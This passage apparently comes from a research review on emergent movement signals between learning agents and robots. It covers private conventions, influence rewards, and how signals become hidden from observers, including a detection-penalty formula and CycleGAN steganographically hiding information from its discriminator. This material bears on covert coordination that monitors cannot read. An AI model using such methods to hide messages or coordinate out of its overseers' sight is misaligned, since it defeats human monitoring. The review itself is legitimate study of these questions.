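Teamwork matters most when the pursuers are slower than the evader, but slow, untrained pursuers almost never catch it, so they have no success to learn from. Training from scratch at 70% of the evader's speed produced no positive reward. Grupen and colleagues therefore combined two curricula. One started the pursuers 20% faster than the evader and slowed them in stages, and the other had them practise running straight at it early in training. Neither curriculum worked without the other. Neither included an instruction to watch one another, but the experimenters still had to arrange much more than Quinn did.

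After this training, the pursuers could catch an evader moving at twice their speed. Pursuers programmed to run straight at the evader stopped catching it once it matched their speed. A hand-written rule for surrounding the evader, which used teammates' positions, failed when the pursuers had 80% of the evader's speed. A team given the same staged training, but whose members could not see one another, also failed at that speed.

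The most useful comparison is with the team whose members couldn't see one another, because they learned in the same way as the successful team. Each had settled into a fixed role, always closing in from the same side. Members of the successful team also had preferred sides but departed from them as the chase developed, which is good evidence that they were using one another's positions.

Grupen and colleagues also measured how strongly the pursuers influenced one another. Their measure is the mutual information between one pursuer's action and a teammate's action at the next step:

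I(action of pursuer i at step t; action of pursuer j at step t + 1)

The measure reached 0.375 bits per step, compared with at most 0.15 for the other methods, and rose as the pursuers became slower relative to the evader. For scale, a hint that lets someone call a fair coin toss correctly 84% of the time carries about 0.375 bits, and one that lets them call it correctly 72% of the time carries about 0.15. The measure isn't proof of communication, since it rose slightly even for pursuers that ignored one another.

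The pursuers' positions were cues, but it is less clear whether they were also signals. A pursuer that moves into a gap blocks the evader's escape whether or not a teammate is watching. Grupen and colleagues noticed that pursuers occasionally moved away from the evader, apparently to keep the formation intact, and took this as encouraging evidence of implicit communication. But the evader also reacts to the formation, so backing off might help simply by changing where the evader runs.

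Researchers could test this by hiding a single pursuer from its teammates during training while still letting it see them. If it still moved the same way, its teammates' responses would probably not explain its movements. Grupen and colleagues instead hid all the pursuers from one another, which changed what each pursuer knew as well as what it could convey.

### Agents that lose their messages

Researchers can also test whether movement can replace a message channel by removing the channel. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried this with two simulated foragers on a five-by-five grid. The grid holds two items with different scores, and the agents must pick up the higher-scoring one at the same moment. Each agent sees only the three-by-three patch around it and can read only one item's score. Both agents gain 1 point plus a speed bonus if they succeed,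 and both lose 1 point if they fail. The agents learned separately, in a population of three, and their reward had no term for communication.

For this comparison, Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues tested the agents only on pairs of high scores, between 160 and 240, because an agent that saw a score of 22 could have inferred on its own that the other item was probably better. Agents that could not send messages succeeded in 40% of episodes when they could not see each other and in 60% when they could. Agents that could send messages but could not see each other succeeded in 85%.

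The agents did better when they could see each other clearly, but this could happen even if their movements conveyed nothing about the scores, because they have to pick up the item together, which is easier when each can see where the other is. A pair that always agreed on an item but chose it at random would succeed half the time. The agents succeeded ten percentage points more often than that, and only this margin suggests that they also used the scores they had seen.

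Successful episodes took about six steps when partners were visible and about five when they were invisible. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues attribute the extra step to signalling, though waiting for a partner to arrive would also take time. A useful further control would be to scramble the view, much as Montes-Gonzalez gave the food-seeking robots false directions. The agents would still see a partner near the item at pick-up, but its route there would come from a different episode. If success then fell towards 50%, the route must have been informative.

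In 2018, Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel reported more recognisable gestures. Their simulated agents normally exchanged symbols, but when symbols were unavailable, they pointed, and they guided and pushed one another. In the set-up Zubek and colleagues outline, the agents move freely around a flat space, and the sender knows which object is the target and what action it requires.

Pointing could plausibly substitute for a symbol because it identifies a place without moving the partner there. Pushing moves the partner, so it is closer to what Smit calls coercion. Guiding could be either, depending on whether the partner follows because of what it has learned about the guide or because the guide leaves it nowhere else to go.

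The way these agents learned also makes the result less relevant to robots that learn on their own. According to Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues, the agents all shared one neural network, and the simulation let the training program calculate how a small change in an action would alter the outcome. Robots in a warehouse would usually have to discover this by trial and error. Sharing a network probably makes agreement easier too, because the same connections produce and interpret gestures. Quinn's robots had some of this advantage because they ended up with near-identical controllers, but those controllers started out random, and only a score guided their improvement.

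### Cars that plan around drivers

The receiver can also be a person who has never trained with the machine. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) had an autonomous car choose its movements by predicting how a human driver would respond. The car's software used a model of the driver to search for the actions that would score best, rather than learning them by trial and error.

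The National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020) describes how researchers build such models. They collect data in a driving simulator, by recording how people drive or by asking which of several ways of driving they prefer. They then look for a reward function that would explain the data, and use it to predict what a driver will do. The autonomous car has its own reward function and takes the driver's likely reaction into account when it plans.

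At an intersection, the car controlled by the planner sometimes backed up slightly, which got the human driver to go first. Sadigh and colleagues had not programmed this as a signal, and their planner had no explicit model of communication. In a study with human drivers, the car seemed able to influence their driving as planned.

Backing up is a good candidate for a signal because it moves the car away from its destination, so it helps mainly through the driver's response. Other movements in the study fit the definition less well. The car blocked two lanes to get a driver to switch to a third, and a poster by Sadigh and colleagues on the same work shows it merging in front of a driver in anticipation of the driver braking. That driver may brake only to avoid a collision, without reading the merge as a message.

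The car's objectives were also less neutral than those of Quinn's robots. The poster lists goals such as making someone slow down or change lane, so the planner was searching for ways to affect a person, though it had no instructions on how to do it. A later article, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, makes this an explicit aim and argues that a car can use other drivers' responses to plan "more efficient and communicative behaviors".

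Planning against a fixed model of human drivers is unlikely to produce a private convention, because the modelled driver doesn't adapt to the car's habits. The planner could favour a movement that means nothing to ordinary drivers only if the model predicted their response wrongly, and the movement would then fail with a real driver. By contrast, B's response at the pillar develops alongside A's habit.

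In 2015, Freek Stulp and colleagues reported a related result with a robot arm. They rewarded success in a task the arm shared with a person, and the arm's motion became easier to read without a separate reward for legibility. Rewarding joint success also favours readable movements because a person who can tell early what the arm is reaching for can start responding sooner.

The person's response affects the score here, but the score does not separately reward being understood. If the person could do equally well by waiting for the arm to finish, the same reward would not favor more legible movement. It also would not stop the arm from developing a movement that only one regular partner could interpret, if that got the task done faster.

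### Who could have read these signals

None of these studies showed that a signal was hidden from anyone, nor were they designed to test this. But the movements they describe suggest what an outsider would need to read the signals.

| Setting | What the movement could convey | What an outsider would probably need |
|---|---|---|
| Two robots choosing a leader | Which robot faced the other first | A view from above |
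| Forager returning to a nest | Which site has the food | The sender's arrival times and a map of the sites |
| Three pursuers and an evader | Where each pursuer is and where it is heading | The same view as the pursuers |
| Foragers without messages | Possibly which item has the higher score | Footage, and a record of the scores to compare it with |
| Car at an intersection | That the other driver can go first | Ordinary driving experience |

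These movements are closely tied to the task. A forager gets back late because the food is far away, and a car that backs up leaves more room in front of it. Someone who understands the task can often guess what such a movement means, whereas the pillar code in the warehouse is arbitrary. The foraging grid comes closest to offering the same free choice of movements as the warehouse, since an agent can often reach an item by several equally short routes. It is also the case where it is least clear what any signal means.

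This evidence is somewhat biased, because researchers are more likely to report signals they have managed to interpret. Quinn analysed one successful run out of 27 in detail. Even in that run, the robots sometimes lined up at almost the same time and then settled their roles by a more complicated procedure, which Quinn left aside. *Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation* (2026) warns that an evolved signal may not do what it intuitively seems to do.

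Differences in terminology can also hide relevant cases. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, a review, treats signals as information an emitter produces intentionally, and describes robots receiving them through dedicated channels such as infrared, visible light or radio. Information a robot gets by watching its neighbours counts as a cue. A survey that followed this definition would not count the pillar code as a signal, even if B used it reliably and B's response had shaped it.

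## Movement signals when being understood is rewarded, and why strangers cannot read them

When training rewards an agent for affecting its partner or for being understood, there is much less doubt that its movements are signals, because the partner's response is part of the score and directly shapes the movement. Such experiments show what kind of code develops and whether anyone besides the training partner can read it, but they can't show that the task alone would have produced the signal.

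### Paying an agent to influence others

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave simulated agents a bonus for changing what other agents did. At the warehouse pillar, the bonus would compare two predictions of B's next choice. One takes account of the side A took. The other averages over the sides A might have taken, weighted by how likely each was. The bonus is the divergence between the two predictions:

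influence = Σ p(b | a, s) · log₂ [ p(b | a, s) / p(b | s) ], with p(b | s) = Σ p(b | a′, s) · p(a′ | s)

The first sum runs over the routes b that B might choose, and the second over the sides a′ that A might have taken. Here a is the side A actually took, and s is what B can see for itself. Suppose A passes on each side half the time, and B takes the detour on nine trips in ten after A passes on the left but on only one in ten after A passes on the right. Averaged over both sides, B takes the detour half the time. When A passes on the left, its bonus is 0.9·log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 bits. The training program multiplies the bonus by a chosen weight and adds the result to the task reward.

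The average of this bonus over many trips equals the mutual information between A's action and B's. Grupen and colleagues measured a similar quantity in their pursuers but did not reward it.

The aisle doesn't appear in the formula. If A chose sides at random and B followed, A would earn the same bonus and B would learn nothing about the pallet. The code becomes informative only if B has its own reason to be selective. Jaques and colleagues make this argument about a version of their experiment in which agents sent symbols. A receiver that earns only task reward can ignore a useless symbol, so a sender must send useful symbols to influence it.

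That protection is weaker for movement, because A can also influence B by getting in its way. In one of their test environments, an agent could open a box in which another agent was trapped, or just collect apples. It never opened the box when it was rewarded only for apples, but opened it in 88% of episodes with the influence bonus. This helped the trapped agent by letting it move around, not by giving it information. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the bonus rewards influence whether or not it benefits either agent.

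### Moving or standing still as a code

In a game called Cleanup, the bonus did produce something much closer to a message. Five agents on a grid earn a point for each apple they pick. Apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't clean and pick at the same time. Each agent sees only the area around it.

In the run that Jaques and colleagues describe, one agent received the influence bonus. It crossed the map only when it was going after an apple and otherwise stood still, while the others wandered as they waited for apples to grow. Once, it set off towards an apple that another agent could not see, and that agent's likely next actions changed. Another time, it turned away from the apple patch, and an agent cleaning the river could infer that no apples had grown. Jaques and colleagues call this a binary code and compare it to the dance bees use to direct one another to food.

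Standing still matters as much to this code as moving does. Suppose apples are present half the time. If the agent always heads for the patch when there are apples, but wanders that way half the time when there are none, its direction conveys only 0.31 bits about whether apples are present. If it stays put when there are none, its movement conveys one full bit. The agent has a reason to go after apples even without signaling, so its stillness is the better candidate for a signal. The agents without the bonus kept wandering, which suggests that the bonus caused the stillness, though the evidence comes from one agent in one run.

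Nobody designed the code, but the experimenters made it unusually easy to develop. The simulation gave each agent the others' actions directly, even when they were out of view. The best-scoring Cleanup setting had a single influencer and also gave the influenced agents a bonus for being influenced. Doing the same in the warehouse would mean broadcasting A's movements to B by radio and rewarding B for reacting. In the table of pillar codes, the apple code therefore belongs with the version that rewards B's correct guesses, not the one that rewards only deliveries.

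The bonus doesn't reliably work either. In experiments by Jaques and colleagues, agents that received it collected more apples than similar agents that saw the same actions but received no bonus. But a master's thesis from Utrecht, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested a bonus combining curiosity with empowerment (an agent's control over what happens next) in Cleanup and a related game. It used a different learning algorithm with untuned settings and found no conclusive evidence that such rewards changed the outcome.

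Engineers might still add an influence bonus just to improve teamwork. In a later experiment by Jaques and colleagues, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and calculated its own bonus from those predictions, so no central program needed access to the other agents' internals. A fleet trained this way could develop movement codes that its engineers did not intend.

In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) used a related bonus to get one agent to steer another through movement alone. Two agents move around a circle and feel a buzz when their positions cross. Only one knows which half of the circle is correct, and it earns points while its partner is in that half. The partner earns nothing for being in either half. The partner went to the correct half when there was a bonus for influencing and being influenced, but did not cooperate without it.

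The first agent could do this because their interaction earned the partner a bonus, which served as bait. The partner only had to know where the interaction was, not what the private information was. Fernando and colleagues say that each agent's policy is specific to the other and that they do not expect it to work with anyone else.

### Why codes become private when partners train together

A code can be private without any pressure to hide it. Strangers are less likely to share a code when more codes work equally well. The pillar allows only two perfect codes, but ten distinguishable movements can stand for five meanings in 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 30,240 ways. If all the movements are equally easy to make, all of these codes earn the same reward.

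*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that involves no message. Two robots that meet head-on can avoid a collision if both swerve left or both swerve right. In each training run, the robots settle on one side at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

The pillar code fails in the same way. Strangers with the same code lose 10 seconds a trip and strangers with opposite codes lose 30, so the average loss over many pairings is 20 seconds, the same as if A had never signalled.

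Partners can also agree on a convention that pays them less but is easier for strangers to find. Treutlein and colleagues describe a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Partners who train together settle on one of the nine and score 1. When players who trained with different partners meet, they match one time in nine and average 0.11. They would score 0.9 if everyone chose the tenth lever, the only one that stands out.

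Researchers have come to expect private conventions when agents train together. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes them as a frequent outcome. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) uses the term "secret handshakes" for conventions that convey what one partner privately knows. Nothing in the training rewards secrecy, although the name suggests deliberate hiding. Private conventions can form even when training includes a bonus meant to help agents understand each other. According to *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026), agents rewarded for looking at the same thing can learn to look at an irrelevant spot together as a cue to start a joint action.

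### A robot arm that learns gestures

Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020) report the most direct test with movement in *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*. They simulated a robot arm with four joints, each free to rotate in three dimensions. The arm is given one of ten meanings, such as "yes", "no" or "come here", and its only task is to convey that meaning by moving for five time steps. An observer network sees the positions and rotations of the joints and guesses the meaning.

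Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

prediction loss = −log p(correct meaning | movement)

energy loss = ‖ I · (change in angular velocity) ‖²

I is the moment of inertia, which measures how hard a part is to turn. With natural logarithms, the prediction loss is 0.11 if the observer gives the correct meaning a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if the probability is 10%. As in Mordatch and Abbeel's experiment, the training program can calculate how a small change in each movement would alter the result, which here is the observer's guess, and it uses this to shape every gesture.

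Bullard and colleagues added random noise to every joint, so gestures with different meanings had to be visibly different. Without the noise, the arm could have expressed different meanings with almost identical movements, because a simulated observer can measure them perfectly.

They also made some meanings more common than others. The most common meaning came up 34% of the time, the second most common half as often, the third a third as often, and so on down to 3.4% for the tenth. Together with the energy loss, this should in principle lead every pair to the same ranking, with the least energetic gesture for the most common meaning. If two meanings have frequencies p₁ > p₂ and the available gestures use energies e₁ < e₂, giving the lower-energy gesture to the more common meaning saves an average of (p₁ − p₂)(e₂ − e₁) in energy compared with the reverse.

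Trained partners understood each other almost perfectly, with or without the energy loss. Pairing arms directly with observers from other pairs worked badly in every version. To give outsiders a better chance, Bullard and colleagues then froze a population of ten arms, trained a new observer on labelled movements from eight of them, and tested it on the other two. They ran this test with two, five and ten meanings.

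| Meanings | Always guessing the commonest | Observer sees raw movements | Observer sees only energy used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.61 |

With ten meanings, an observer that saw everything the arm did scored lower than one that ignored the arm and always guessed the most common meaning. An observer that was given only the amount of energy used scored almost twice as high. Energy can be calculated from the movement, so the first observer had all the information it needed, but it did not learn which part of that information was common to all the arms.

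An inspector who looks at movement and finds nothing may therefore have missed a signal. The observer was a network trained on about eight million labelled movements, yet it failed to read a code that another observer could partly read from a single number. However, the experimenters had, in effect, told that other observer that only the energy mattered.

Even with the hint, about four guesses in ten were wrong. One reason is that ten meanings can be ranked by energy in 10! (about 3.6 million) ways, and many of these rankings are nearly as good as the best. According to the formula for the saving, putting the two most common meanings in the right order saves 45 times as much energy as doing so for the two rarest, if the difference in energy between the two gestures is the same. In runs with five meanings, the most common meaning nearly always kept the least energetic gesture, but the rarer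 ones kept changing places.

Bullard and colleagues tried to reduce this reshuffling by first training the arms to use little energy for every meaning. With ten meanings, the new observer's score on raw movements rose to 0.56, well above the 0.34 for guessing. But with two and five meanings, the observer still did no better than guessing on raw movements after the same pretraining, so the improvement may not be dependable. In their introduction, Bullard and colleagues also attribute the 0.61 to pretraining, but in their results they list that score for arms without it.

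### When energy makes a code readable

A simpler version of the experiment shows the effect of energy more clearly. Bullard and colleagues replaced the arm with ten separate actions, each using a different amount of energy, and reduced the meanings to five. Partners trained together scored 0.97 with or without the energy loss. When the researchers swapped partners between separately trained pairs, the score was 0.15 without the energy loss and 0.58 with it. Always guessing the most common meaning would have scored 0.44. There were only five pairs in each condition and the scores varied widely, but the difference is large.

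The advantage mostly disappears when several actions use the same energy. Energy then narrows the choice to a group of actions, but pairs still choose arbitrarily within the group. With 17 actions but only five energy levels, strangers scored 0.20 without the energy loss and 0.35 with it, both below simple guessing. A real arm is closer to this case because it can make very many different movements that take about the same effort.

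A follow-up, *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (Bullard, Kiela and colleagues, 2021), illustrates the same problem with a robot that drives to a square on a grid and a camera that guesses the robot's meaning from where it stops. The researchers found that part of the problem was incomplete training. When every action used a different amount of energy, strangers scored 0.42 on average, but 0.96 when the researchers kept only the best-performing tenth of the trained pairs. When several actions used the same amount of energy, keeping the best pairs raised the score only from 0.24 to 0.57, because those pairs had good codes that differed from one another.

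Further improvement required changing the training. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) proposed shuffling interchangeable options between partners during training, so that neither can rely on an arbitrary choice. This requires knowing in advance which options are interchangeable. The 2021 study found them by comparing the codes of separately trained pairs and identifying relabellings that turned one code into another. It then shuffled the actions that these relabellings exchanged. Strangers and original partners both scored 0.93 after this change.

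This worked only when training penalized energy use and some meanings were more common than others. With unequal frequencies but no energy penalty, the score was 0.27, and with equal frequencies it was 0.20, the same as guessing at random among five meanings. An earlier workshop paper, Bullard, Foerster and colleagues' *Towards Emerging Nonverbal Communication Protocols for Multi-Robot Populations*, suggests why. With 100 equally common meanings, the arms used about the same energy for each one, so an outsider could not use energy to tell the meanings apart.

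Shuffling does not always leave a usable code. If training swapped left and right at the pillar at random, B could no longer learn anything from which side A chose. The pair would have to do without a signal or find one whose options were not interchangeable, such as pausing for a blocked aisle and driving on for a clear one. Benintendi and colleagues make a similar point about two players who must pick the same card out of five. Shuffling stops them from always choosing green, but gives them no other way to agree. Their solution lets each player see where the other's attention is and adjust to it during the game. This improved scores with strangers in all three games tested, but it relies on a direct feed of the partner's attention, which a camera would not record.

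### More partners, wider conventions

Training with many partners also makes codes less private, because a quirk that only one partner understands brings little reward. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) studied populations of agents that communicated with symbols rather than movements. The agents met in random pairs and took turns speaking and listening. The speaker named an item in a scene, and the listener had to pick it out. Each agent learned only from its own exchanges, and listeners also learned to imitate speakers. The populations converged on shared symbols, and the more widely members agreed on a code, the easier it was to learn.

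However, Sriraman and colleagues expect a group that regularly works together to develop a shared convention, and isolated groups to develop different ones. Training a whole warehouse fleet together might therefore replace many private pillar codes with one that every robot in the fleet can read. A robot from another company, or a person who had never seen the fleet, still could not read it.

An agent trained with partners from many separate runs instead learns to work out a partner's convention from its behaviour and follow it. Sriraman and colleagues add partners that can adapt to some conventions but not others, so their agent also learns to steer a partner towards a better convention. Such an agent has less need for a code of its own. It could also be quite good at reading other robots' codes, since its training rewards roughly that skill.

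### What an outsider could still find out

A code that strangers fail to read is only weakly secret. In cross-play, a receiver has to act on a code it has never seen, usually without a chance to learn it, but an outsider with recordings has more time. At the pillar, an outsider who sees one trip and knows the state of the aisle can tell which of the two perfect codes a pair is using. With ten meanings in the proportions Bullard and colleagues used, an outsider would need about 87 labelled examples for a 95% chance of seeing the rarest meaning at least once. Noise would increase that number, but the original observer also had to learn the code from labelled examples.

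The new observer's score of 0.30 does not contradict this, because none of its labelled examples came from the two arms it had to read. It shows that knowing eight private codes did not help the observer much in reading a new one. Bullard and colleagues did not report how well an outsider could read an arm after studying labelled examples from that arm, which would be the more relevant test for someone inspecting a particular robot.

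An outsider may not need labels. If they can tell the gestures apart and know how often each meaning comes up, the most common gesture probably stands for the most common meaning. Seeing about 70 gestures would usually be enough to tell the two most common meanings apart this way. The two rarest have such similar frequencies that it would take about 20,000 gestures. When all meanings are equally common, counting doesn't help, and the outsider needs labels or some knowledge of the task.

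None of these codes was hard to notice, either. An observer who could not interpret the arm would still see it making different gestures, which had to be distinct because of noise on the joints. But a code can become easier to read and harder to notice at the same time. In the workshop experiment, penalising energy reduced the torque the arms used by a factor of 10 to 100. It also gave strangers a rule for reading the gestures, as long as some meanings were more common than others. The receiver must still be able to distinguish such small gestures from the noise in its view, so an outsider with an equally good view could detect them, but one with a blurry ceiling camera might not.

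## How a signal becomes hidden

Training pushes a robot to hide a signal only if being noticed lowers its score and the receiver can read something that an outsider can't. *The Evolution of Covert Signaling* (Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath, 2017) describes a similar situation among people, who may use covert signals to coordinate without provoking those with different preferences. An energy penalty can make a gesture too small for a blurry camera to detect, but it gives the robot no reason to hide the gesture from a better camera.

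### Adding detection to the score

The pressures on robot A can be written as one sum:

score = w_T · task + w_R · receiver's gain − w_E · energy − w_D · detection

The formula separates these terms to keep track of them, but a real training program often mixes them in a single reward, and some may be there unintentionally.

At the pillar, every term can be measured in seconds per trip. As before, a code saves 10b seconds for B, where b is how much more often B takes the detour on blocked trips than on clear ones. The score falls by w_D seconds for each unit of d, where d is how much more often someone watching the camera guesses "blocked" when the aisle is blocked than when it is clear.

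The original pillar code has b = 1 and d = 1, so it adds 10 − w_D to the score. Suppose A could instead lean slightly as it passes. B is close enough to read the lean fairly well (b = 0.8), the camera mostly misses it (d = 0.1), and leaning takes half a second. The lean then adds 7.5 − 0.1w_D. This is more than the pillar code adds once w_D is above about 2.8 seconds, and it stays positive until w_D reaches 75. Above 75, A scores highest by not signaling at all.

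Suppose the camera can read the lean as well as B can, so that d is also 0.8. The lean is then never the best choice. A keeps the obvious code while w_D is below 10 and stops signalling above that. If the receiver has no advantage over the camera, penalising detection removes the signal instead of hiding it.

If w_D is set to zero, A uses whichever code is clearest and easiest to produce. Strangers may still be unable to read it, because partners who train together drift away from shared language. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) calls this the benign version of a private convention. Without w_R, A gains nothing by informing B, and the detection penalty removes even accidental cues. Without w_E, nothing limits how much extra movement A uses to signal or to disguise the signal. Without w_T, A has no reason to keep making deliveries,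 so a signal has no ordinary work to blend in with.

B's advantage in this example is a better view. A history of training with A could also help, as could a shared secret. Suppose left means "blocked" on half of all trips and "clear" on the other half, depending on something that both robots know and the outsider doesn't. The outsider then learns nothing about the aisle from A's side, while B still gains one bit:

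I(aisle; side) = 0, but I(aisle; side | shared secret) = 1

This shows what a secret could do, but training would still have to find such a code, and both robots would have to use the secret in the same way.

An experiment with messages instead of movements suggests that the receiver's advantage matters. In *Emergent Covert Signaling in Adversarial Reference Games*, Yu, Mu and Goodman (2022) had a speaker refer to something in a way that a listener would understand but an adversary would not. The agents could learn to signal covertly when they had extra training time or shared knowledge that the adversary lacked. Training against the adversary also left them with fewer messages, each with more possible meanings. An ambiguous message is useful only to a listener who can work out which meaning applies, so some of the secrecy probably came from what the partners already knew.

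### Photographs hidden in maps

The clearest case of a system hiding a signal without being told to comes from image translation. CycleGAN is a system of neural networks that learns to turn one kind of image into another without matched examples. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turned photographs into maps, and another, G, turned maps into photographs.

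Training scored the networks in two main ways. For realism, a third network called a discriminator tried to tell F's maps from real ones, and F did better when the discriminator failed. A fourth network judged G's photographs in the same way. For reconstruction, training compared each original image with the result of translating it and then translating it back:

reconstruction loss = ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

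Here x is a photograph and y is a map. *StegoGAN*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, keeps settings from the original CycleGAN that give the reconstruction loss ten times the weight of the realism loss.

Chu and colleagues noticed that the reconstructed photographs contained details that were not visible in the maps. One original photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. F produced a map in which the roof was solid grey, yet G reproduced the dots in exactly the right places when it turned the map back into a photograph. When the researchers boosted the contrast of the map, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern in areas that had looked empty.

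They then added random noise to the maps to see whether G was using this pattern. Noise of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could, and saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across the image had little effect. This suggests that the faint pattern, not the visible map, held most of the information about the photograph.

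The two losses together reward hiding, although neither includes a term for it. A correct map shows a roof as plain grey whatever is on it, so many different photographs have the same correct map. If F draws only that map, G has no information about where the dots were, and the reconstruction loss stays high. If F draws the dots visibly, the discriminator can tell that the map is fake. A faint pattern that encodes the dots lowers the reconstruction loss without raising the adversarial loss. A grey patch of ten by ten pixels has 300 colour values, so F could in principle store 300 bits there by raising some values by one brightness level and leaving the others unchanged.

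The discriminator is a weak outsider because it is never shown both a real map and a generated map of the same place, as *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) points out. It therefore has nothing to compare a suspicious patch with. G gets the same pixels as the discriminator, so G's advantage comes entirely from training with F. In the formula for the score, the reconstruction term is the receiver's gain and the realism term is a detection penalty, although the realism term was meant only to make the maps look right.

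The receiver's adaptation also makes this a signal and not just a cue. As training went on, Chu and colleagues needed smaller and smaller changes to a map to make G produce a chosen photograph. They describe this growing sensitivity as cooperation with F. It suggests that a code can become hidden gradually, since a sender can make its signal fainter as the receiver gets better at detecting it.

Chu and colleagues also tested how the code worked by adding a tree in each of two places in a photograph of a field and recording how each tree changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, both trees appeared in the reconstruction. But when they added one of the changes to a completely different map, it did not always produce a tree. An inspector who worked out the pattern for a tree on one map might therefore fail to recognise a tree on another.

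Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) described similar hiding in *Focus on Content not Noise*, where they used CycleGAN to turn drawings of cell nuclei into realistic microscope images. In one severe case, the image showed only a single nucleus, but the second network recovered the whole drawing from it almost perfectly. A microscope image with missing nuclei can still look real, so the discriminator probably did little to penalize the omission.

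Chu and colleagues attribute the hiding to photographs containing more information than maps, but this may not be the only cause. Bashkirova and colleagues also trained CycleGAN to turn one computer-generated actor into another. Both actors performed the same actions against the same background, so neither set of images should have contained much more information than the other. The standard CycleGAN was still about six times as sensitive to noise as a version trained with noise, which suggests that it was hiding something there too.

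It is less clear how much of this would carry over to robots. CycleGAN's training program, like the one in the gesture experiments, can calculate the effect of every small change, which is rarely possible for warehouse robots. G also receives the map exactly as F produced it, whereas a robot's wheels and its partner's sensors both add noise. A code as delicate as CycleGAN's might not survive that noise, although training with noise could produce a more robust one.

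### What stopped the hiding

Researchers have tried several ways to stop CycleGAN from hiding information, and their attempts help show which parts of the training were responsible. In *Reducing Steganography in Cycle-Consistency GANs*, Porav, Musat and Newman (2019) put a denoiser between the two translating networks to remove faint, fine-grained patterns. Utz and colleagues explain that the denoiser stays fixed during training and affects only the reconstruction loss, so the discriminator still judges the original output. Porav and colleagues used the system to translate between day and night scenes. Its images were better than a standard CycleGAN's for training another network to label the parts of a scene.

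Utz and colleagues used a simpler filter that removed the finest half of the detail. A network trained on the resulting images to find nuclei scored 5.4 percentage points higher on a measure that accounts for both missed nuclei and false alarms. The filter removed the hidden message, so the reconstructed drawings now matched the images, but the first network's images still did not always show the same nuclei as the original drawings.

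Bashkirova and colleagues tried two other changes. The first added random noise to each translated image before it reached the second network. The second gave an extra discriminator the original image and its reconstruction side by side and trained it to identify the fake. In the experiment with the two actors, sensitivity to noise fell from 6.5 to 1.1 with the first change and to 2.4 with the second. The average squared error of the translations also fell, from 32.5 to 22.2 and 23.6 respectively. With the extra discriminator, however, the network still tended to hide information about road markings in its translations of street scenes.

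Bashkirova and colleagues also found that translations improved substantially when they gave less weight to reconstructing the more detailed kind of image. Lowering this weight, w_R, reduces the gain from hiding information. Similarly, a robot team might hide less if its score depended less on the receiver getting every detail right.

Engineers can provide an open channel, such as a radio at the pillar, instead of blocking the hidden code. Chu and colleagues suggested adding a fourth channel to the map's three colour channels to hold the missing information. Wu and colleagues provided a similar channel inside the network. Their system separates features that have no counterpart in the other kind of image and passes them directly to the second network. It also adds noise to the image to disrupt any hidden pattern.

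### Robots that gave away less about food

Competition alone can put pressure on robots to hide information. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) evolved groups of ten simulated robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. For every 50 milliseconds it spent at a source, a robot gained a point if the source was food and lost one if it was poison. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Robots neither gained nor lost points for using the light, and *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*, a later review, notes that the scenario did not especially encourage communication.

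The robots used their lights differently depending on who benefited. In 20 runs, the robots in each group were genetically identical, and the experimenters selected whole groups for the next generation. In 12 of these runs, the robots tended to light up near the food and approach blue lights. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided the lights.

When the robots were unrelated and the experimenters selected the best individuals, the robots instead tended to light up when they were far from the food. Only eight robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed one another away, so a robot could lose out by attracting others to the food. In 17 of 20 runs, the others were still attracted to blue light, and the groups did worse than groups whose lights the experimenters had disabled. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* links a robot's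 strategy more generally to how closely its interests match those of its relatives.

Floreano and colleagues also found that a well-established code was hard to abandon, as Bernard and colleagues later did with their foragers. None of the identical robots selected as groups switched between signalling food and signalling poison in the last 200 generations. Four runs switched to signalling food in two of the other conditions, where robots signalled poison much less consistently. A detection penalty introduced late in training might therefore fail to move robots from an obvious code to a hidden one, unless the change could happen in small steps, as seems to have happened in CycleGAN.

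Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, studied the competitive case more closely. They first made the robots switch on their blue lights at random, half the time. As the robots got better at finding the food and staying there, more of the light came from near the food, and other robots evolved to approach it. The light was a cue, informative only because of where the robots were.

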